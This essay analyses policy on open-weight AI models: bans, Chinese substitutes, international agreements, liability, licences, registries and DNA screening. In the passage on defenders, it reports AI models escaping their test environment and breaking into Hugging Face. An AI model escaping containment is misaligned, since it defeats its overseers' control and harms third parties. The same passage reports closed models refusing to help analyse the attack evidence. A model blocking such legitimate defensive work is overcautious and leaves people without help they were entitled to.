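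MacCarthy also thinks people couldn't get or run a banned model without the hosting sites and cloud companies that a ban could reach. This is too strong, because they could get the file from another user and run a small model without a server. But it is roughly true for most people who want to use a trillion-weight model, since few would spend $64,000 on their own hardware. MacCarthy sees offshore facilities and companies as the main gap, and hopes to close it through cooperation with China.

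His comparison with guns is the weakest, because a smuggler has to make or steal every extra gun, while an extra copy of a file costs almost nothing. Child abuse images are a better comparison because they are files too, and the ban on them is plainly worth having although it has never eliminated them. But each image does harm when someone makes or views it, so every reduction helps, whereas most people who run a banned model would harm nobody.

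Critics reply that the most dangerous users are the least deterred. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people use a model and a hundred of them plan serious crimes. If 95% of the ordinary users obey a ban but only 10% of the criminals do, about 50,000 people still use the model, including 90 of the criminals. The large fall in users makes the ban look successful, but it prevents only a tenth of the serious crime and takes a useful tool away from about 950,000 people.

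The 10% figure matters most, and it depends on the model and the criminal. A lone teenager with a laptop may well give up on a model that needs a server, but an organised group probably won't. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Justice Department links the hacking group Scattered Spider to more than $100 million in ransom payments. Sixteen linked desktops would cost less than a thousandth of that. Foreign intelligence services have their own servers.

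Gomes adds that restricting models makes their use harder to monitor. He expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled chips, with no records for an investigator to request. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models at home, where no cloud company can monitor them. He also cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

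That survey shows that people ignore workplace rules, but breaking an employer's rule is much less serious than committing a crime. It also doesn't show whether total use fell. If a ban makes nine-tenths of users stop and the rest hide their use, the regulator can no longer monitor those who remain but may still have reduced the harm. Gomes concedes that access limits can reduce real risks in some cases, especially for extreme capabilities. He argues more narrowly that people need a supervised alternative, such as subsidised, monitored cloud services. The British film blocks support this claim, since affected users turned partly to legal services.

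A partial ban, like removable safeguards, works best against accidents, because ordinary companies would obey it. It would delay deliberate misuse only to a limited extent, and only when the model is large and the people misusing it don't have servers.

The delay would also affect defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Uren, Hugging Face staff first asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, running on their own hardware, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A ban could exempt security teams, but they would need permission and a working copy before an attack began.

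## Models released from other countries

Most arguments against licensing open weights involve foreign models. Critics say that if an American regulator refuses a release, people will download an equally capable model from China. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere. The answer depends on how long foreign developers take to catch up and whether they and their governments stay willing to publish, both of which could change.

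### The fight over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The Wire China (2026) reports that within a day Kimi K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for building web pages, becoming the first Chinese model to lead it. In the eleven days before Moonshot published the weights, American officials and companies argued in public about whether to restrict models like Kimi K3.

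Officials had already had this argument in private. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures they considered in 2025:

| Measure | Who considered it | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List | Commerce Department | Cut off American access without a licence |
| Issue a warning about Chinese models | National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office | Discourage companies from using them |
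| Make hosts liable | White House | Companies could host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and paid for breaches |
| Write supply-chain rules | Commerce Department | Keep Chinese open models out of domestic supply chains |

Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and Kimi K3 had given supporters a new reason to try again.

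The administration publicly complained more about theft than misuse. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended open weights and ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that a White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed.

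How much Moonshot gained from distillation is unclear. Greg Brockman of OpenAI thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's. Uren cites two other sceptics: Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks people overstate its effect in general. The timing gives the sceptics some support, because the June export order meant that Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the public for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Moonshot could still have copied a lot in that time, or used older Claude models.

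The Entity List would probably have done less than officials hoped. It restricts what American companies may supply to a listed organisation, and someone who downloads a free file supplies nothing. Hugging Face, an American company, used GLM-5.2 that July even though its developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was already on the list. A listing might still deter cautious companies from using a model, or stop a cloud provider from doing business with its developer.

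#### Who opposed a ban

David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. One anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, those companies or their allies suggested a ban. The companies took different positions in public.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, has about 270 signatories. They include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, as well as chip makers such as AMD and Intel and companies that host or use open models, such as Hugging Face and DoorDash. The letter doesn't mention China. It concedes that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions, but asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to address unlawful copying of closed models through targeted laws.

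Anthropic didn't sign the letter, though Amodei agreed with much of it and also opposed a ban. Besides the mandatory testing described earlier, Anthropic proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation. Unlike a licence, these two measures are mainly meant to prevent an authoritarian government from building the strongest models for its own army and police. That is Amodei's greatest fear, and he considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes the weights. He also expects chip controls to help indirectly with misuse, because they slow developers whom American law can't reach.

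Nvidia also opposed a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). By the end of July, few, if any, large AI companies publicly supported one.

#### What the government decided

The government never announced a final decision. In August it left open models out of its review framework, which was poorly suited to Chinese models anyway because it relies on companies wanting to be on good terms with Washington. A source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said officials were separately negotiating limits on Chinese models, mainly on access and government purchases.

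Zhou notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the US government had listed no Chinese company over distillation by mid-October. In November the Commerce Department instead targeted the developers' supply of computing with the rule on overseas data centres. Americans could still download Kimi K3 and, from 4 November, its successor.

### When the substitute arrived

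By July, China had produced a substitute for the best American models for building web pages, but not for hacking. The British and American institutes found Kimi K3 well behind at hacking, and substitutes for that use came later. People on both sides nevertheless talked in July as if China had already matched the best American models in general.

In September Z.ai released a new open-weight model. An American developer reported that it could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The account comes from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's Select Committee on China. In November, 148 days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to its partners, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in three of AISI's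 simulations.

Both comparisons put the delay at about five months. The committees' chairmen conclude that China is no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity, but the delay in their own example is only about a month shorter than that and falls within the four to seven months that AISI measured in July.

If Anthropic had asked in June to publish the weights of Mythos 5, a regulator's refusal would have kept that level of hacking ability from the public for about five months, judging by these tests. That is long enough to repair a lot of software. The substitution argument is therefore wrong, for some months, about companies that lead the frontier, but right about companies that follow them, such as Amazon with Ergo. In practice it is right about most applicants, because the leading American companies rarely want to publish their best models. Meta's plan to release the next Muse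 Spark may become the main exception.

The argument is strongest for countries with no leading developer. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A South Korean licensing requirement would not have reached a developer in China, and a ban on using the model would have done little to deter someone already willing to break into banks.

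#### Counting the developers who could publish a match

The wait for a substitute also depends on how many foreign developers are able to publish one. Suppose each of them brings out a major model every T months, each one's next model will match the one the regulator refused, and the release dates are unrelated. With n developers, the average wait for the first match is:

**average wait = T ÷ (n + 1)**

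| Foreign developers able to match it | A major model every 6 months | A major model every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 2 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 6 months |

The four-developer row roughly describes China, where Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all publish strong models. The formula applies best when the model refused a license is only slightly ahead of theirs. If the refused model is at the closed frontier, like Mythos 5, the next Chinese release usually falls short of it, so the wait for a comparable one is longer.

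American policy may now be lengthening T. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American developers are also making distillation harder. According to Zhou, in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the restrictions on computing and distillation together as a sudden threat to methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

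If all four companies slowed to one major model a year, the average wait would double to 2.4 months. Under the formula used earlier, that would also double the small benefit of a domestic licence. But a company that wants Washington to relax the controls has reason to describe their effects as severe. And if Ball and Lambert are right about distillation, blocking it will hurt Chinese developers less than American officials expect.

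### How far Americans rely on Chinese models

Spending is a poor measure of how much a free model is used. Airbnb and DoorDash both told House investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, but IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports considerable use by both companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

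DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. This doesn't necessarily show heavy reliance, since the minimum total is only $125,000 and some deployments may have been little more than trials. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, would take six months. It could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

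The chairmen compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash's answers suggest the comparison is exaggerated, at least for now, because a company can usually replace a model without replacing any hardware. Finding out where the models are used is harder than replacing them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one of Moonshot's, and the public learned this only when an independent developer discovered it.

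Two broader measures also point to wide use, though not only by Americans. Mozilla found that Chinese models held the lead on OpenRouter. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026, more than for any other developer's models. However, OpenRouter attracts people who shop around for cheap models, and many of the derivatives may be experiments that nobody else has run.

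### What a national licence would cost

The drawbacks of licensing depend on which models need a licence. If the requirement covers only domestic developers, it burdens American open-weight companies while Chinese ones can release models as before. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones at home and give up leadership in open models to other countries. A light review with a short deadline would not necessarily have much of either effect, but a slow one could.

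If American open weights became scarce or late, more governments would probably build on Chinese ones. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are language models. Of the 40 whose developers disclose how they built them, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and another four do so in part. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to more improvements, which bring more adoption. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's frontier-model strategy may already be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

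If the licence covers every model used in the country, Chinese developers face the same test as American ones, but American businesses lose access to any model whose developer fails it or doesn't apply. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily. A rule that removed most Chinese models would therefore remove most of the competition from open-weight models, and some closed developers could charge more.

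Safety researchers who need to examine a model's weights would also have to work on older models. Hugging Face could not have used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in if the law had kept that model off its servers. The industry letter generalises from cases like this, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology. One incident can't settle that question, but it shows that a law could deprive law-abiding defenders of a model while attackers kept their copies.

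Narrower rules would be less burdensome. The House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to create an "AI bill of materials" showing buyers which models a product contains. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American open-weight programme and systematic evaluation of Chinese models among the chairmen's twelve recommendations. These ideas respond to worries about dependence and hidden behaviour, and some are sensible on those grounds. They would do very little about criminals, who are not subject to federal contracting rules.

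Foreign developers are becoming slightly easier to influence. Alibaba and Moonshot now seek a share of revenue from outside companies that host their newest models, and some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms. Earning money from American hosts gives a developer a reason to submit its model for an American test, as Just Security and MacCarthy hope developers will. Developers that give their weights away and earn nothing in the United States have much less reason to do so.

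### Whether Beijing will go on allowing releases

The substitution argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to release open-weight models. Their government has encouraged them so far. The House Homeland Security Committee says that the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing keep loss-making developers in business. The committee quotes researchers at a state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports that tie foreign users to Chinese technology.

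The companies also have commercial motives. A Z.ai manager quoted by Uren said his company had to be open "for people to use our models." Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to train new models while serving customers worldwide, and that publishing models lets others run them on their own computers. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged the releases that now worry American officials. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed but resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

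#### The rules at home

China regulates AI services more closely than it regulates model weights. The content checks described earlier come from rules that took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Officials did not design these checks to test whether someone abroad could use published weights to attack, for example, a power station.

Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, by law or otherwise. He infers that officials didn't consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but Webster warns against reading too much into this. In the same speech, Xi asked for AI to be secure and controllable, and for better protection against losing control of it.

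Webster doubts that dissidents using open models to organise would change Chinese officials' minds about allowing open releases, because the state watches the networks they would need to reach anyone. A serious cyberattack on China seems more likely to do so, as does a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen. Even then, Beijing might order developers to filter their training data and still allow releases. Because Chinese models trail American ones, officials may also expect the Americans to run into any new danger first, which would give Beijing time to halt a release.

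#### The draft export controls

Beijing has been preparing for that possibility. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials had held closed-door talks since June about limiting foreign access to the best models, with options ranging from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable models in China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report, published nine days before Xi's speech, that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that one option was to bar public release altogether.

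On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but would not cover foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

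The exemption makes sense for the same practical reason as the American one for published software, and it covers Kimi K3 and its predecessors. But a new model isn't public before its release, so its developer would apparently need the simplified licence if the model is restricted. If the final rules work that way, China will require a government licence to publish some weights before any Western country does. The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish promptly, in case the final list is stricter.

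Beijing has so far used its new power with restraint. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites state media reports that both companies could take their models abroad. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared.

Commentators disagree about whether China will keep releasing open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, but isn't doing so. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, treats the draft as a possible shift in China's long-standing support for open weights. Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) goes furthest, predicting that China's most powerful models probably won't stay freely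 downloadable. Events since the draft best fit the Straits Times' view, but they cover only one autumn, and no Chinese model has yet led the world in a dangerous ability.

#### What a Chinese restriction would do to the argument

If China restricted open-weight releases, for whatever reason, the substitution argument would be much weaker. American open-weight developers, who trail Chinese ones by about three months, would catch up and then be the first to release models at each new level of ability. A US refusal to license one of those models would then delay open models at that level for everyone, until a developer in a third country reached it.

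Models already published would remain permanently available, so refusing to license a model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro would still achieve nothing. The Chinese government also couldn't allow open release at home while forbidding it abroad, because a single user could upload the file to a foreign site. A developer could keep a model in China only by keeping it closed.

The supply of Chinese substitutes depends on a decision that Beijing makes anew with each release and that other governments might influence. American policymakers therefore can't treat that supply as fixed.

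### An agreement between the countries that train leading models

Amodei and MacCarthy both want to influence that decision through cooperation with China. An agreement would need to cover only about ten companies, all easy to find. Four Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and perhaps half a dozen others could join them at or near the front, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France. A government that tried to control models after publication would instead have to deal with more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, and with users who don't have to tell anyone what they are doing.

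A modest international agreement would ask each government to make its own developers pass agreed tests before publishing the weights of a model above some level of capability. It wouldn't limit what anyone trains in secret, so it wouldn't address Amodei's greatest fear. But compliance would be far easier to check than with a limit on training, because anyone can download published weights and see what the model does.

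| What the other government would want to know | How it could find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Which powerful models are about to come out | Developers give notice, and officials compare it with known chip purchases | A hidden project could still publish without notice |
| Whether the tested model is the published one | Compare hashes of the two files | None, if the tester records the hash first |
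| Whether the tests were hard enough | Run its own tests on a hosted version before release | Each side wants to keep its best hacking tests secret |
| Whether someone published without testing | Download the model and test it | The weights are already out |

Governments have already done part of what the third row describes without an agreement. Britain and the United States reported on Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. If Moonshot had promised to wait for foreign testers and the result had been alarming, it would still have had time to stop the release. Testing a hosted version isn't enough by itself, because testers also need to modify the model. A developer could let them do so on its own machines without handing over the weights.

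The earlier table of waiting times shows why an agreement has to be nearly complete. With four outside developers each producing a major model every six months, the average wait for a match is 1.2 months. If three of them join, the wait rises only to three months. The last developer to join makes the largest difference, so it can ask for the most in return.

Nuclear export controls are a precedent for cooperation between rivals. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree limits on nuclear exports. They distrusted each other deeply, but none of them wanted more countries to have the bomb. Biology may offer a similar common interest today, since a pandemic would not spare the country whose model helped to start it. Limits on open-weight models would be harder to enforce, however. If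 a nuclear supplier breaks an agreement, other countries may intercept the equipment or stop the next shipment, but a developer can make a model's weights available everywhere with a single release.

#### Doubts

The two governments may not agree on what is dangerous. Hacking is the most urgent problem for a regulator, but both countries' intelligence services want that ability for themselves. Each government might also suspect the other of using the tests to learn about its models, or of deliberately failing a competitor's product. An agreement limited to biological weapons would avoid much of this, but would leave hacking to national rules.

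American policy also has aims that can conflict. Amodei wants to deny China chips and win its help with testing. The two are compatible if Beijing sees testing as being in its own interest. If it doesn't, the most valuable thing Washington could offer may be the computing that the November rule takes away, and neither Amodei nor the House chairmen propose to trade it. Webster's point about followers is another obstacle. If Chinese officials expect to see trouble in America first, they lose nothing by keeping their options open and have little reason to promise anything in advance.

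A government could also cheat in ways that are hard to prove, such as letting a company's weights "leak" and blaming a thief. Real leaks do happen, as with Meta's first LLaMA model, and the other side would see the file but not who had released it. An agreement would therefore need rules on how well developers protect their weights. Enforcing those rules would mean inspecting companies' security, which is far more intrusive than testing their finished products.

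The number of developers won't stay small, either. Of the 40 government-backed language model projects whose origins are known, 21 involve building at least one model from scratch. Most of these models are probably far from the frontier, but they will still matter if they reach the level the agreement defines as dangerous. Reaching that level will also get much cheaper if training efficiency keeps improving at the rate assumed earlier. An agreement that began with three governments and ten companies might need dozens of members within three years, including some that took no part in the race or in the talks that produced the agreement.

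## Controls for models already released

Nobody can withhold Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 or any other model that people have already downloaded. A government can still regulate the businesses that use these models, punish people who misuse them, restrict the sale of things an attacker would need, and secure the systems an attacker would need to break into. Like a licence, each measure works only through people the law can reach.

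| Measure | Who has to cooperate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on businesses | Companies that build products on a model | Private users |
| Penalties for harmful use | Offenders whom investigators can identify | Foreign governments and well-hidden criminals |
| Liability | Developers and hosts with assets in the country | Developers abroad, or with little money |
| Private licence terms | People who agreed to them | Anyone who got the file another way |
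| Registry | Developers and business users | Private users |
| DNA screening | Companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it | Sellers that don't screen, and other routes to a pathogen |
| Early access for defenders | Software makers and the operators of important systems | Organisations that are slow to install fixes |

### Businesses that build on open models

A regulator can inspect and fine a company that puts an open-weight model into a product, because the company has an address, records and customers who complain. The law could require the company to keep the model's safeguards on, test them again after fine-tuning, limit what an agent may do without a person's approval, and report serious incidents. These duties would mainly prevent accidents, since someone who wants to misuse the same model can run it at home, where the duties don't apply.

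Nobel and colleagues suggest a "duty to inquire" that would grow with the risk. Before relying on an open model, a business would have to read its model card (the document that describes the model) and any notices of known flaws. A bakery using the model to write advertisements would need to check very little, while a hospital would need to check a great deal. American courts haven't settled when published documentation creates such a duty.

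Documentation for open-weight models is often sparse at present. For *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, but only 75% of the cards included specific safety information. Many cards included a warning that the model might produce harmful content but didn't describe any test or failure. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, and the cards rarely disclosed which other models had supplied training data.

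A legislature could forbid domestic companies to use a model in medical devices, for example, until somebody has published test results for it. The developer, the hosting company or the business using the model could run the tests. The duty begins when a business uses the model, so the rule would work for models released years ago. It would also work for foreign models, even though a legislature can't easily make a Chinese developer publish test results.

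### Punishing harmful use

Fraud, hacking and making biological weapons are crimes whether or not the offender uses AI. Penalties place almost no burden on law-abiding users, which is a great advantage over a licence. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes a lawsuit that San Francisco's city attorney filed in August 2024 against the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Investigators can find such sites because the sites have to be visible to customers.

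Most crimes have a victim, so the police can start an investigation there even when the model runs on a private computer. They have more trouble when the offender is abroad. Sokhansanj cites a Russian-backed propaganda outlet that published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it adopted GPT-3. GPT-3 was a closed model, so OpenAI could in principle close the outlet's account. If the outlet had used an open-weight model, nobody could have cut off its access, and it would have had little reason to fear an American fine.

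Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $50,000 and has a 2% chance of conviction. To outweigh the gain, the penalty would have to feel as bad as losing $2.5 million. If better policing raised the chance to 20%, a penalty equivalent to $250,000 would be enough. Funding investigators may therefore deter more crime than lengthening sentences.

Investigators also need to hear about attacks. The Trump administration's AI task force has discussed getting critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). When the article was written in November, the American law that supports sharing such information was due to expire in December.

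### Suing developers and hosts

Someone who sues a developer for negligence generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Nobel and colleagues explain why such claims are difficult with open weights. The developer can argue that a stranger modified the model and that it had no control over what happened next. Open-source licences almost always disclaim liability, and American courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. But a developer that publishes its internal safety tests gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it. Nobel and colleagues conclude that the most irreversible kind of openness "may carry the least legal risk".

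They suggest that lawmakers could narrow these defences where a reckless release leads to physical or emotional harm, and protect developers who disclose information that others need for safety checks. Sokhansanj also wants legal safe harbours for responsible developers and users. A broad rule could leave open-weight development to the richest firms, because volunteer projects can't afford years of litigation.

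The EU's 2024 product liability directive deals with part of this problem. It treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into something it sells can be liable for defects in that software. This puts the risk on a business that can test the product and buy insurance. However, Nobel and colleagues object that the directive doesn't clearly separate component developers from companies that sell finished products.

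New liability rules would do little about the original release of an existing model, because courts are reluctant to apply new duties to past conduct. They could apply to a hosting site, though, because it supplies the file again with every download. Nobel and colleagues raise the possibility of holding hosts liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented. A host would find it hard to call misuse unforeseeable if it offered a version advertised as having no safeguards. But hosts might also remove harmless models to avoid lawsuits.

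American policy on liability is unsettled. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later, its task force urged regulators not to punish AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks (Marchive, 2026, *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*). Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes this as leniency for companies that report critical incidents. The two positions are compatible because victims could still sue a company that regulators chose not to punish. But the offer would help open-weight developers less, because they often won't know about an incident on someone else's computer and so can't report it.

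### Private terms as a substitute

Developers could try to regulate use themselves by forbidding harmful uses in their copyright licences. Such a licence works because copying a protected work without permission is unlawful, so the owner can attach conditions to the permission. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, users don't need permission to copy them.

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets the weights, while people choose only the data and methods. Copyright also doesn't protect purely functional things. The best counterargument is that copyright does protect object code, which only machines read. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, and nobody wrote the weights. Copyright probably does protect the short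 program that runs a model, but users can easily switch to another.

A developer could instead rely on contract law, which binds only the people who agreed to the terms. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from the official source, but someone who gets the file from a friend, or from a site that left the terms out, has not agreed to them. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use. Meta stopped sending takedown notices over its first LLaMA model after copies had spread and recipients began to contest the notices. Developers also have a reason not to sue. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it, and a court victory could help those websites sue them.

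Most popular models have no terms that ban particular uses. Chae and colleagues found that on 11 January 2026, 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT. The model card or licence mentioned a use policy for only 21.2%. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use, change and share the work. It lists all the conditions for sharing it, and none of them bans particular uses. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it.

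Chae and colleagues want standard use policies and new licences written for open weights. These would make the rules clearer to businesses that want to follow them. But even if every developer adopted them, the licences couldn't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise, or bind anyone who never agreed to them.

Statutes can bind licensees directly, without relying on copyright. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a contract term that makes licensees preserve a model's ability to mark its outputs. A developer that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system. Another reason Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes is that companies use private terms to keep out competitors and can use them to discourage honest research.

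### A registry without a licence

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each government keep a database of advanced models. Before deploying a model, its developer would report who made it, its size and training compute, the kind of data used, the test results and whether the weights are open. The developer would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Governments could fine a developer a percentage of its turnover for failing to register, and businesses would have to check that any advanced model they used was registered.

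The check by businesses is especially useful for open weights because a foreign developer that might ignore a fine still has a reason to register if it wants American or European companies to use its model. McKernon and colleagues would keep sensitive entries confidential. A business would need only a public list of model names and file hashes to check what it had downloaded, so the regulator could keep the rest private.

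McKernon and colleagues advise against attaching a licence or mandatory standards to the registry for now. They argue that those tools work in mature industries because people there understand the risks and how to reduce them. In AI, safety tests, laboratory security and incident reporting were still immature, so a government would be enforcing rules whose effects it didn't understand. Licences and standards would also require more staff and money from both governments and developers, delay releases and provoke opposition from developers. A simple registry would collect the evidence for better rules, and governments could introduce licensing separately later if it proved worthwhile.

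The argument that tests are immature is weaker now for hacking, because government institutes can compare models' hacking abilities in some detail. It still applies to resistance to tampering, since most defences have failed when outsiders tested them. However, the advice to wait suits closed models better than open ones, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. A registry alone would record the release of the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability, but not prevent it.

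McKernon and colleagues would require registration only for models above a capability threshold, set just above the best models of the time, partly to spare developers from registering old ones. A registry meant to manage models already released should also include those that businesses still use, and let a host or user register a model if its developer won't. Officials could then warn affected companies when someone finds a flaw. New York's registration scheme won't make such warnings possible because it covers only large developers.

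### Screening orders for DNA

A model can explain how to make a virus, but the person who asked still needs physical materials. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and confirm who the customer is. These checks work the same way whichever model the customer used, and whether or not anyone removed its safeguards.

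On 5 November 2026 the White House made such screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and report suspicious ones. Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

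The US policy on synthetic DNA doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy also covers only new machines, and that there are ways to alter DNA without ordering it (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, based on reporting by the journal Science). In the same article, Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could get around the 50-nucleotide minimum by splitting an order among suppliers.

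The biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% screened, and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. If suppliers merely turned the buyer away, three attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the first refusal led to an arrest, the chance would stay at 28%. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters almost as much as refusing them.

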